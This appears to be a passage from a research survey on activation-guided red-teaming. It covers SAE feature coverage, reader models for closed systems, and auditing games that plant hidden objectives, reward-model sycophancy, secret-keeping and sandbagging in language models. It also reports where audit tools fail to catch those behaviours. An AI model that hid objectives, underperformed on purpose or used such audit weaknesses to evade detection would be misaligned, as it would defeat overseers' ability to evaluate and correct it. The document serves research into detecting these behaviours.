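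Absorption is a related defect, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs where both should be active. A feature for "asks for instructions" might stay inactive on a request for lock-picking instructions because a lock-picking feature already represents both the topic and the request. The tester would then count the general feature as uncovered and waste effort on prompts to activate it. He and colleagues suggest that splitting and absorption may explain why, on attention outputs, their SAEs with 65,000 features were less stable than those with 16,000. Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training, which requires smaller subsets of the features to reconstruct the activation by themselves. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team's own post, describes this as a way to reduce absorption.

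Two training runs with the same settings can also produce different features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) cites a study titled "Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features." For a few combinations of layer, width and sparsity, McDougall and colleagues released extra SAEs that differ only in their random starting values. A tester could score the same suite on each of them to see how much the coverage figure varies before treating a small gain as meaningful.

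An SAE's performance also depends on its training text and on which tokens were left out. Gemma Scope's SAEs did worst on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages, which Lieberum and colleagues attribute to the mostly English training data. A red-teamer who tries jailbreaks in other languages would be using the SAEs where they perform worst. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, a similar release for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, left out start, end and padding tokens. Qwen-Scope also filtered out unusually large activations without giving the exact cut-off, so the researchers had to try three values. A tester who guesses the cut-off wrong will run the SAE on activations unlike those it was trained on.

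Even with a dictionary free of these defects, testers would still have to decide when a prompt covers a feature. Templeton and colleagues found that their Golden Gate Bridge feature responded most strongly to mentions of the bridge and more weakly to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that most of the feature's activations are unrelated to the bridge. With a low activation threshold, a prompt about the Eiffel Tower could therefore count as covering the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

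The wording around a request can also change which features respond. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, took 1,000 prompts and compared the effects of small edits, such as changed punctuation, with those of adding irrelevant context or a formatting wrapper. In all 27 SAEs they tested, across eight models, context and wrappers caused larger recurring changes in the features than small edits did. They did not measure coverage, but a tester who keeps every prompt that activates a new feature would probably keep some that only repeat an old request in a new wrapper. Keeping these can still be useful, because many jailbreaks are wrappers.

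### Are SAE features worth counting?

The best-known negative result comes from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, whose five authors include two members of the Gemma Scope team. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, and trained probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The ordinary probes, including logistic regression, used the activations directly, while the SAE probes used up to 128 features, the ones that differed most between the two classes.

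For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method that did best on validation data, first from ordinary probes alone and then with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on the test data. They then tried harder conditions where they had expected SAEs to help, with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, but the SAE probes brought no improvement on average. The SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression on data that differed from the training data, such as text in another language.

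This is strong evidence against using SAEs to detect a concept that the tester can already name and has examples of. It is weaker evidence against using them to measure coverage, which is meant for cases where nobody has labelled examples. But if probes on raw activations find concepts that the features represent less well, a coverage score will miss some of those concepts too.

Later work has moved on to other questions without overturning the result. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* uses the 113 tasks to compare SAE designs, scoring each by the accuracy of its best one or five features. A high score shows that one dictionary is better than another, but not that it beats a plain probe. Mei and Ma trained classifiers on SAE features to recognise harmful prompts, then predicted where rewording would repeatedly cause errors. Adding the changes in a small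 set of features to the classifier's original confidence raised the ranking score (0.5 is chance) from 0.863 to 0.935 on Gemma 3 4B and from 0.901 to 0.958 on Llama 3.1 8B. The features therefore carry safety-relevant information, but the experiment measured the classifier's errors, not whether the language model gave harmful replies.

There is also direct evidence that some features affect the model's output. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) checked whether the ten tokens each feature promotes most were variants of one word or idea. Only 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, removing a passing feature changed the model's score for its top token more than removing a matched failing feature did, in 88% to 100% of pairs at each layer tested.

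The figure of about a quarter depends on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer. Their test also covers only individual tokens, so a meaningful feature, such as one for sarcasm, could fail it. Still, the result suggests that a coverage score adds up very different kinds of units, in proportions that change with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of features that passed rose from near zero in the first layers to over half in the last.

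Other results suggest that a separate dictionary may be unnecessary. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports this finding for units that already exist in a model's feed-forward layers, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* argues that many transcoder features are essentially individual neurons. Counting the existing units would avoid training a dictionary, but scores on the neuron-level criteria in Wei and colleagues' experiments rose most when someone added harmless prompts.

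Google DeepMind's interpretability team has become less enthusiastic about SAEs too, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team has deprioritized fundamental research on them. Both Gemma Scope papers list finding new jailbreaks among the open problems the dictionaries might help with. A direct test would count the failures found by equal-sized test suites, one chosen by SAE coverage and others by RACC or at random. Until someone does this, SAE coverage seems reasonable as a check on variety but unproven as a way to find more failures.

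### Who decides what counts as covered

If a developer offers to run an external tester's prompts and return the active features, its staff will already have chosen the layer, the width, the training text, the excluded tokens and the usual number of active features. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU SAEs, whose training also sets a separate threshold for each feature, so even the δ_i in the coverage formula comes with the dictionary. These choices matter even if the developer has no bad intent. A team that picks the million-feature SAE because it takes less compute to run will report much higher coverage than one that picks the 34-million-feature version.

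Outsiders can check these choices for Gemma. Kantamneni and colleagues, Mei and Ma, and Liu and Deng all ran their own experiments on Google DeepMind's SAEs, and anyone who distrusts those SAEs can train another set using the public weights. Outsiders cannot generate activations from Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4o, so they can do neither and have to work from what the developer publishes.

A tester in that position could still ask the developer to run the same suite through two SAEs with different widths or random starts and report both scores. The tester could also ask for the reconstruction error on their own prompts, which is the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary fails to reproduce. On ordinary text at layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measured this error at about 19% for an SAE with 16,000 features and 15% for one with 64,000,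 even though the larger one had fewer features active per token. If the error were much higher on jailbreaks in Swahili, for example, the tester would know not to trust the coverage score for those prompts.

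## Testing a closed model with an open model's dictionary

A tester who cannot generate a closed model's activations could send it prompts, collect the replies, and run both through an open-weight model that has a public SAE. The tester could then compute a coverage score from the features that activate in the open model, using nothing from the developer beyond ordinary replies. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls the open model in this arrangement the reader model. A more general term is surrogate, for a model that stands in for one that is inaccessible or takes a lot of compute to run. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, uses a surrogate that needs less compute to help choose the examples on which researchers test a large model.

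With a good enough reader model, testers could do activation-guided red-teaming without access to the closed model's internals. The evidence so far suggests that a reader model is good at measuring how varied a set of texts is, but gives much less information about what those texts do inside the closed model.

### Feature activation coverage

Li and colleagues have the most developed version of coverage by SAE features, which they use to build training data. They trained a 65,536-feature SAE on layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using about 113 million tokens. Training took about four and a half hours on four Nvidia H100 GPUs, which many outside testers could afford.

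GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then read the ten passages that activated each feature most strongly and rated the feature's relevance to a task. Two annotators checked samples of the features it selected, and both found the feature relevant in 84% to 86% of cases. The anchor texts, a large reference collection, activate some of the selected features. Feature activation coverage is the share of those that the generated texts also activate. Li and colleagues skip the fixed opening tokens of the chat format, because every text would otherwise cover the features those tokens activate.

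The toxicity task is to train a classifier that recognises harmful user requests. The anchor texts were 8,637 examples from a public dataset, and 214 relevant features were missing from the starting data. One relevant feature responds to questions about whom or what to rob, and the generator wrote a request for advice on stealing from a rich neighbour to activate it. When the generator's instructions included a strongly and a weakly activating example, its texts activated 81.8% of the missing features at a threshold of zero, compared with 69.6% without the examples. At a threshold of 1.0, these figures fall to 45.8% and 40.8%, so many of the covered features had activated only weakly.

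Li and colleagues kept 200 new texts for toxicity detection, 300 for reward modelling (predicting which of two answers people prefer), 3 for steering and 2,000 for instruction following. They then compared models trained with these texts to models trained with the same number of texts from other synthesis methods.

| Task and measure | Missing features | Starting score | With the new texts | Best other method |
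|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection, area under the precision–recall curve | 214 | 39.0 | 62.6 | 58.8 |
| Reward modelling, accuracy | 312 | 62.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |
| Steering sycophancy, change in accuracy | 5 | 16.7 | 40.7 | 21.3 |
| Steering survival instinct, change in accuracy | 7 | −2.0 | 40.0 | 23.3 |
| Instruction following, win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 2,004 | 1.8 | 21.3 | 11.1 |

The reported gains over the starting scores are probably overstated for the first two tasks. The paper gives the same starting scores whether the team trained only a final classification layer or also added low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights spread through the model, so some of the improvement may come from the adapters. With only the final layer trained, the toxicity score rose from 39.0 to 49.1, compared with 45.4 for the best other method.

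### Dense embeddings as a proxy

A tester could skip the SAE and instead cluster dense embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model produces for whole texts, then count how many clusters the prompts reach. Li and colleagues argue that this only approximates feature coverage. They match each SAE feature to the cluster that most often contains texts activating it, and the dense method counts the feature as covered whenever any generated text falls in that cluster. If a feature for burglary and a feature for bank robbery both matched a cluster about theft, a single prompt about burglary would mark both as covered.

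Li and colleagues prove that the dense method's error is at least the share of features it wrongly counts as covered, which cannot be negative. This is true by definition, and SAE coverage has no error in the proof only because they chose it as the quantity to measure.

Their experiment gives better evidence. Texts written to fill gaps between dense clusters raised the toxicity detection score from 39.0 to 45.6, compared with 50.6 for texts targeting randomly chosen SAE features and 62.6 for texts targeting missing SAE features. The 62.6 comes from runs with adapters. The paper's ablations train only the final layer unless otherwise stated, and the paper doesn't specify which setup produced the other two scores. If those runs trained only the final layer, the 45.6 for dense clusters should be compared with 49.1 instead of 62.6, and most of the advantage would disappear.

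The same proof can be used against reader models. If a tester uses the reader's features to estimate which of the closed model's features a suite has activated, some of the reader's features will count as covered even though the corresponding part of the closed model has not responded.

### Do features carry over between model families?

Li and colleagues conclude from two experiments that the Llama, Mistral and Qwen model families share a feature space. In the first, they found the missing features in Llama, had Llama write texts for them, and trained toxicity classifiers on Llama, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which come from three different companies. The scores rose by 10.2, 19.6 and 16.8 points, respectively. In the second, they varied which model supplied the features, which one wrote the texts and which one they trained. Qwen2 scored 1.6 to 5.1 points higher with Llama's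 features than with its own, whichever model wrote the texts.

However, these experiments measured how well the trained classifiers worked, not whether texts written for Llama's missing features also activated missing features in Mistral or Qwen2. Varied examples of harmful requests would probably help any classifier, and Qwen2 may have done better with Llama's features because Llama's dictionary was better. In the paper's counts, Mistral has the most toxicity-related features and Qwen2 has the fewest explicitly toxic ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to differences in safety training, but training the dictionaries separately would also cause some of the variation, because coverage depends on the SAE as well as the model.

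More direct comparisons find partial overlap. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, note that researchers can match only a minority of features between separately trained SAEs. They instead trained a single dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, and the shared dictionary kept 96.6% of the explained variance of SAEs trained for each model alone. Most of its features served all four models about equally. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) also trains one SAE for several models and compares their strongest features on matched inputs. For any two models, about 60% of the features among the 32 strongest in either were among the 32 strongest in both, so the two models had roughly 24 of their 32 strongest features in common.

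That is substantial agreement, but both methods need activations from every model, which a reader is supposed to make unnecessary. They also train the models' encoders or adapters to agree, so an ordinary reader would probably match a closed model less well. Ognev and colleagues can add a new model without changing the dictionary or its labels, but they have to train a new encoder and decoder on that model's activations. A developer could do this for a closed model, which would give the tester coverage figures based on features the developer had not chosen.

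It is also uncertain how far the agreement extends. Ognev and colleagues describe as contested the idea that models trained on similar data converge on similar representations, and claim only that a shared dictionary is possible for the models they tested.

### What readers have found in closed models' replies

Reader models have been more successful at comparing what models write. Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B with an SAE from Goodfire, an interpretability company, as the reader. They ran each reply through it, recorded the highest value of every feature, and looked for features that were more common in one set of replies than in another. A language model turned the largest differences into hypotheses, and a language model also checked how many replies had each hypothesized property.

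On 1,000 chat prompts, this showed that xAI's Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models. Replies from five generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, discussed trade-offs more and more. In a comparison on coding problems, which is closer to safety testing, 19 percentage points more of Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies showed structured thinking when a system prompt told it that it was being evaluated. This matters to red-teamers because test results are weaker evidence about ordinary use if a model behaves differently when told about the test. All of these findings required only the models' replies, and the reader used between half and an eighth as many tokens as language models used when asked to compare the replies directly.

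A reader model can only report concepts that its SAE has learned and that someone has labelled. Goodfire's SAE has 65,536 features, but Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521. They suggest this may be because Goodfire removed "a significant portion of harmful features", the ones a red-teamer would most want to count. Some failures may also be easier to see without features. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that summaries written by language models reveal strategic shifts and failure modes that are hard to detect from activations alone.

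A tester who can also see the closed model's word probabilities, but not its activations, can include them in the dictionary's training data. *BehaviorBox* (2025) trains an SAE on a word's embedding joined to the probabilities that the compared models give that word. The SAE's features can therefore mark the kinds of text on which one model predicts better than another.

### Where text coverage and target coverage differ

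Let C_reader(T) be the share of the reader's features that a set of texts T activates, and C_target(T) the share of the tested model's features. C_reader(T) measures how diverse the texts are, as the reader represents them, while C_target(T) measures how much of the tested model's own computation they trigger. If T contains only prompts, C_reader(T) does not depend on the tested model, so two closed models with different flaws would get the same score. Adding the replies brings in some information about the tested model, but only what appears in its writing.

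Tulu-3, an open model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, learned a harmless quirk from its training data. Jiang and colleagues used their reader to search 10,000 training examples and noticed that answers to certain maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". When they tested Tulu-3 on new prompts, it used the phrase mainly on problems that had several parts and a character in them, and sometimes on coding problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never used it.

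Suppose a tester without the training data builds a suite by reader coverage, and the suite already contains lists, maths problems and stories with characters. A multi-part problem about a character would probably activate no new feature in the reader, so the tester would discard the prompt that triggers the quirk. The tester would be more likely to keep it when using a score for pairs of concepts, such as RACC's. If the tester did send the prompt, the reader could detect the odd phrase in the reply.

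A hidden objective may not leave such an obvious phrase. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a method that separates what a model shares with others from what is specific to it. The researchers train a dictionary on a panel of models, fit a decoder for a new target, and put whatever the shared features don't explain into a separate residual channel. They trained three hidden objectives into a Mistral model and a Qwen model, and in all six cases the highest-ranked residual feature matched the hidden objective. Intervening on these features suppressed the behaviour.

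These hidden objectives therefore showed up most clearly outside the shared features, and a reader has no residual channel for the closed model. The audit requires the target's activations to find them, as do the methods in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026). One of those methods trains an SAE on the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and its base model's activations on the same text.

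Text can also affect a model in ways that are not apparent from its content. In experiments on subliminal learning, researchers prompt a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers, and the student sometimes shows a preference for cats too. A reader model would presumably find only number features in the training data. It is unclear how general the effect is, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA fine-tuning.

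Evidence also suggests that the gap may be small for some models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) cites work showing that fine-tuning mostly adjusts circuits a model already has. If so, a dictionary for an open base model would still describe most of what a closed product built on it does. This doesn't help with the leading closed models, whose base versions are not public.

| Claim a tester might make | Is a reader model enough? |
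|---|---|
| The prompts cover many subjects and styles | Yes, for concepts in its dictionary |
| The suite has no prompts about a given concept | Yes, for concepts in its dictionary |
| The closed model's replies differ from another model's in some way | Yes, if someone then checks the replies |
| The prompts activated most of the closed model's features | No |
| A certain internal feature causes the bad replies | No |
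| The closed model has no hidden objective | No |

Full access to the internals would not prove the last claim either, but it would let the tester examine parts of the model that a reader cannot show.

### Measuring the gap on open models

Researchers could measure how much a reader misses by treating an open model as if it were closed. For example, the target could be a Gemma 3 model, which already has a full set of SAEs, and the reader a Llama or Qwen model. From a large pool of prompts, they would choose one suite of 100 by reader coverage, one by the target's own coverage and several at random, and score them all on the target. The reader's value as a substitute is then

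v = (C_target(reader's suite) − C_target(random suites)) / (C_target(target's suite) − C_target(random suites))

A v of 1 means the reader's suite covered as many of the target's features as the suite chosen with the target's own dictionary, and a v of 0 means it covered no more than random suites did. If the random suites covered 30% of the target's features, the reader's suite 36% and the target's suite 40%, v would be 0.6.

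Two SAEs trained on the same model also disagree, so the researchers would need to repeat the calculation, replacing the reader with a second SAE trained on the target. If that SAE scored only 0.7, a reader's score of 0.6 would be close to the best possible. Li and colleagues extracted features from three model families, so they probably already have most of what they need for this comparison.

The second part of the experiment would test whether the difference matters for finding failures. The researchers would train several hidden behaviours, each with its own trigger, into every target and count how many each suite set off. The targets could include fine-tuned versions of the reader, models from other families, and models much larger than the reader. Crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on two models' activations at once, could show which features exist in only one of them, and *Cross-Architecture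 Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends them to models with different architectures. If the reader missed more triggers as the size gap between it and the target widened, that would be a reason to distrust it on frontier models, which are probably larger than any open model with a public SAE.

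## The hidden-objective audit: teams with and without internals

Since 2025, researchers have planted behaviours in models to compare ways of finding them. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another group tries to identify it without being told what it is. The first group knows the answer, so it can score the second. If some players can see the model's internals and others see only its replies, comparing their scores also gives some idea of how much the internals help.

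### The 2025 game

Later auditing games build on the one that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The hidden objective was reward-model sycophancy, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026). A reward model stands in for human judges by scoring a language model's answers during training, and it can have biases. A model with this objective gives answers the reward model would score highly, even when they are worse for the user. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues also trained their model not to reveal the objective, as *AuditBench* notes.

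Four teams examined the model without knowing its hidden objective, and three found it. The team that failed could only use the model through an API, which returns its replies. Goyal and colleagues contrast this team with a successful team that had both the weights and the training data.

SAEs were one of several techniques in the game, and Szablewski and colleagues credit the teams' success to looking at which features were active. Another technique got the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The idea, which Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues explain in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), is that training a model to keep a secret probably affects mainly what it writes as the assistant. This technique doesn't use activations, but it needs more control over the text format than a normal chat window gives.

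The result shows that a team with weights and data can beat a team with neither, but not how much of the advantage came from the internals. *AuditBench* credits this game with the idea of training a model on documents that describe its behaviour, and anyone who can search such documents has a good chance of finding the behaviour without an SAE. Separating the effects of the weights and the data would have required one team with only the weights and another with only the data. Only one team was limited to the API, so its failure could also reflect its skill or luck.

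### Models that underperform on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a harder game with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examined whether testers could spot sandbagging, where a model does worse on a test than it could. Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide on safeguards, so a sandbagging model could end up with too few.

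A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, which let the red team prove that the models still had the ability. The other three were harmless. The 2025 game had no harmless models designed to draw false alarms. A blue team of about the same size received the weights of all five models and a small trusted model for comparison. It had 160 person-hours for a first phase without training or gradients, then 80 more for a second phase in which it could fine-tune the models.

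The table gives the blue team's overall probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, whereas random guessing would get two or three right. After phase one, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It probably exaggerated its probabilities, because the rules required at least 90% on every sandbagging model to win. Even so, the team was suspicious of every harmless model.

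In the first phase, the team relied mostly on black-box methods. It read transcripts, with help from AI agents, and tried many prompts to see whether the scores would jump. Both methods led the team to suspect harmless models. For example, it found Yew's behaviour suspicious, although Yew was just the trusted comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. These methods had worked better in an easier trial game, where the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models, had some suspicion of the other, and raised no false alarms.

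The blue team also trained probes to score activations as honest or deceptive. The probes gave clearly raised deception scores for Cedar on many tests, and Taylor and colleagues consider them arguably the best method of the first phase. But odd habits in some models, such as overusing double negatives, also raised the scores, and the probe for Oak didn't work properly. Internals access had given the team a correct warning about Cedar, but the team couldn't tell which readings to trust, so it gave the probes little weight.

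Fine-tuning helped more. The team trained a model on one correct worked example from a test and measured how much its score rose. Cedar's gains were large, roughly equal to the amount by which it had underperformed. Oak would have gained about 35 percentage points on the one test where it underperformed, as Taylor and colleagues later found, but the team ran out of time to train on that kind of test. The method also raised the score of Baobab, a harmless model, by 10 points on difficult science questions, so the team kept suspecting it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging rather than to detect it. An external tester could do the same through a fine-tuning interface.

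The blue team did not use SAEs because training one for each model would have taken too long, so even testers with access to the weights may not have one. After the game, when they knew the answers, the researchers tried Goodfire's public SAE on Cedar and Oak, both derived from Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the most active features related to programming errors, hedging and refusal, which could have been a clue. However, the original Llama model's strongest feature on the same tests was one for refusing unethical requests, although it hadn't refused anything. This would probably have led a blue team to suspect a harmless model. Taylor and colleagues remain divided on whether the SAE would have helped.

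### Automated auditors

Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so later studies mostly use language models as auditors. Researchers can then run the same audit with different tools and compare the results.

Cywiński and colleagues trained three kinds of secret-keeping model. One gives hints about a secret word, another follows an encoded instruction without decoding it for the user, and the third answers as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. A smaller language model guessed the secret, either from a single exchange or with one technique's help. Prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply (for example "My secret is:") and lets the model continue, worked best. Prefilling and a variant applied to the user's turn succeeded over 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. No technique worked well on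 the secret word when the auditor asked about it directly.

SAE features and similar activation readings also improved the guesses, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case the secret doesn't appear in the activations. This limits every method that reads activations, including coverage scoring, because a tester sees only what the prompt makes the model compute.

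*AuditBench* is much larger, with 56 target models. The researchers trained 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery or a bias towards Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each model was taught one behaviour, using either documents about it or example conversations, and then given one of two kinds of training to stop it from confessing. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most setups it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

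| Extra tool | Reads or changes activations | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, writing the user's turn, or plain text completion | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three, with a helper model writing many prompts | No | 51.6–58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

White-box tools, which use the model's internals, performed worse than the helper-model versions of the black-box tools. On the easiest group of models, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. SAEs gave little benefit on any group.

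The best result for SAEs was on a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with SAE features and in only 1 of 16 without them, because features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. However, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with each of two black-box tools. The model was one of the 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools, so the SAE result may somewhat overstate how useful SAEs are.

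In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether white-box tools look useful only because the auditor hasn't asked the model the right question. They trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule. The model was given ten facts about each case, but the rule used only one to four of them. They taught some versions to explain the true rule and others to explain a false one, and did not train the rest to give explanations. The auditor saw ten decisions and the output of one tool, then predicted the model's decisions in other cases.

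| What the auditor saw besides ten decisions | No explanations trained | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

Asking the models worked better than any internal tool when they explained themselves truthfully. When they did not, only the gradient methods gave consistent gains, roughly three to five points, which is modest given error margins of about two points on each figure. The SAE tool, which used Gemma Scope features, had no reliable effect. Zhong and colleagues also tested whether scores from the SAE features identified which of the ten facts the rule depended on, and the scores did no better than chance.

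In this experiment, gradients helped and reading activations didn't, which matters for what testers request because gradients need deeper access. But Zhong and colleagues gave the auditor ten random cases and measured how well it predicted decisions, so SAE features could still be useful for finding unusual inputs.

### Why the results differ

The tools' success depends heavily on how the researchers trained the behaviour into the model. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, even though both groups had the same 14 behaviours. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Cywiński and colleagues corrected an earlier draft of their paper for a similar reason. They had trained two kinds of model on narrow data about the secret, which left strong traces in the activations and made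 the white-box tools look unrealistically effective on the secret-word model. They then added ten times as much unrelated chat data.

Szablewski and colleagues studied this problem directly. They trained harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, into 61 small models by seven methods, and matched the models so that each quirk appeared about equally often. The tools included activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With an oracle, an investigator identified the quirk about 41% of the time on average. The figure was about 11% when the researchers instead worked the quirk into the data from the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise. They also found that mixing in unrelated data does not reliably make a quirk harder to read, so the correction by Cywiński and colleagues may not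 have been enough. The SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

Most of the strongest results in that study came from comparing a model with its version from before the quirk. A developer can presumably make this comparison with earlier versions of its own models, but an external tester needs the developer to provide activations from both versions. Szablewski and colleagues also point out that many frontier models have no natural version to compare with.

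The auditor's prior knowledge matters too. Cywiński and colleagues told their auditor what kind of secret to look for, so in one setting it only had to guess between male and female. In *Pando*, a simple program that used no internals but assumed the hidden rule was a decision tree reached 78.5% on the models with false explanations. The best internal tool, relevance patching, reached 78.7%, so knowing the form of the answer helped about as much as the tool did. In real red-teaming, nobody knows the form of the answer, and any advantage from internals could be larger or smaller than in these tests.

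The blue team in the sandbagging game knew exactly which flaw to look for, but it also expected to find sandbagging and so misread ordinary mistakes as evidence of it. An auditor who expects a flaw is likely to misread SAE features in the same way, because almost any model will have a few active features with alarming labels.

Even a tool that gives the right information can fail if the auditor doesn't use it well. On a model that writes code to pass specific tests instead of solving the problem, the SAE in *AuditBench* showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. The agent also used black-box tools poorly. It never called plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it, and the tool did much better once a helper model wrote the prompts. A stronger agent than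 Claude Haiku 4.5 might therefore get more out of the SAE features, which could change the ranking of tools.

The SAE tool also had a disadvantage unrelated to its features: it used 50 fixed prompts, while the helper model wrote new ones aimed at the target. No white-box tool helped to find one of the behaviours, which was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. But when the helper model had the target write the user's side of conversations, the target produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models. The advantage came from reaching the right input, which is also the purpose of activation-guided red-teaming. None of these studies let the auditor choose its prompts by coverage, so the poor results for SAEs are evidence against reading features from a fixed list of prompts, but provide little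 evidence about using features to search for prompts.

In these studies, "black-box" access often includes more than a normal product offers. External testers need the developer's permission for prefilling, writing the user's turn and completing text without the chat format. These methods reveal no activations or weights, so a developer worried about trade secrets should find them easier to allow than access to internals.

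### What planted behaviours show about natural failures

Planted behaviours allow a fair comparison of tools because the evaluators know what there was to find. They are much less reliable for estimating how often an audit of a real model would succeed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool's gains in auditing games carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

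It's unclear whether natural flaws would be easier or harder to find than planted ones. *AuditBench* cites research showing that fine-tuning on narrow data changes a small, readable part of a model, which would make planted behaviours too easy to find. Taylor and colleagues worry about the opposite, because their sandbagging models learned directly when to underperform and never had to reason about it in writing. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might write them out, and a tester could catch it by reading them. Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool that fails on simple planted rules is unlikely to work on harder real cases. That seems right for their task, but a tool could be good at finding one kind of flaw and bad at finding another.

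Rare failures are the biggest gap. If a model misbehaves on one in 100,000 ordinary prompts, a fixed set of 50 ordinary prompts has about a 0.05% chance of including one that triggers the failure, so a tool that reads activations on that set would almost never record a failure. Such tools can still work in auditing games because planting a behaviour often leaves traces in the activations on unrelated text. Szablewski and colleagues tested their activation oracles this way, on prompts that did not trigger the planted behaviour. A failure that comes from a gap in safety training, such as a jailbreak that works only in one language and format, may leave no such trace, and then a tester has to find a prompt that triggers it.

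## Trading access against data and compute: an experiment of November 2026

The hidden-objective game of 2025 could not separate the effect of the auditors' access from that of their data. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published an experiment that separately varies how far into the model an auditor can see, how many queries the auditor can make, and how much compute the auditor can apply to the results. If these resources can replace one another, a tester without access to a model's internals might do an equally good audit with more data or compute.

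### How the experiment works

The auditor is a probe, here a small neural network that Goyal and colleagues train to do one audit task. They train it on examples with known answers and score it on examples it hasn't seen. They write a bundle of resources as r = (ℓ, n, p), where ℓ is the access level, n is the number of queries and p is the number of parameters in the probe. As described earlier, the access levels run from the output alone (level 0) inward to the first hidden layer. For simple classifiers, though, level 1 is the raw score behind the prediction. An auditor at any level also sees everything from the levels below it.

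For every bundle on a grid of values, they train the probe 64 times with different random choices of data and starting weights. They also try various probe designs, and define

P(r) = the best score that any of these designs reaches with the resources r

A level curve connects bundles with the same P(r). If a curve runs from a bundle with little access and many queries to one with more access and fewer queries, the auditor can trade one resource for the other. If it runs parallel to the probe-size axis, a bigger probe doesn't help. P(r) is a lower bound, because someone might find a better method that uses the same resources.

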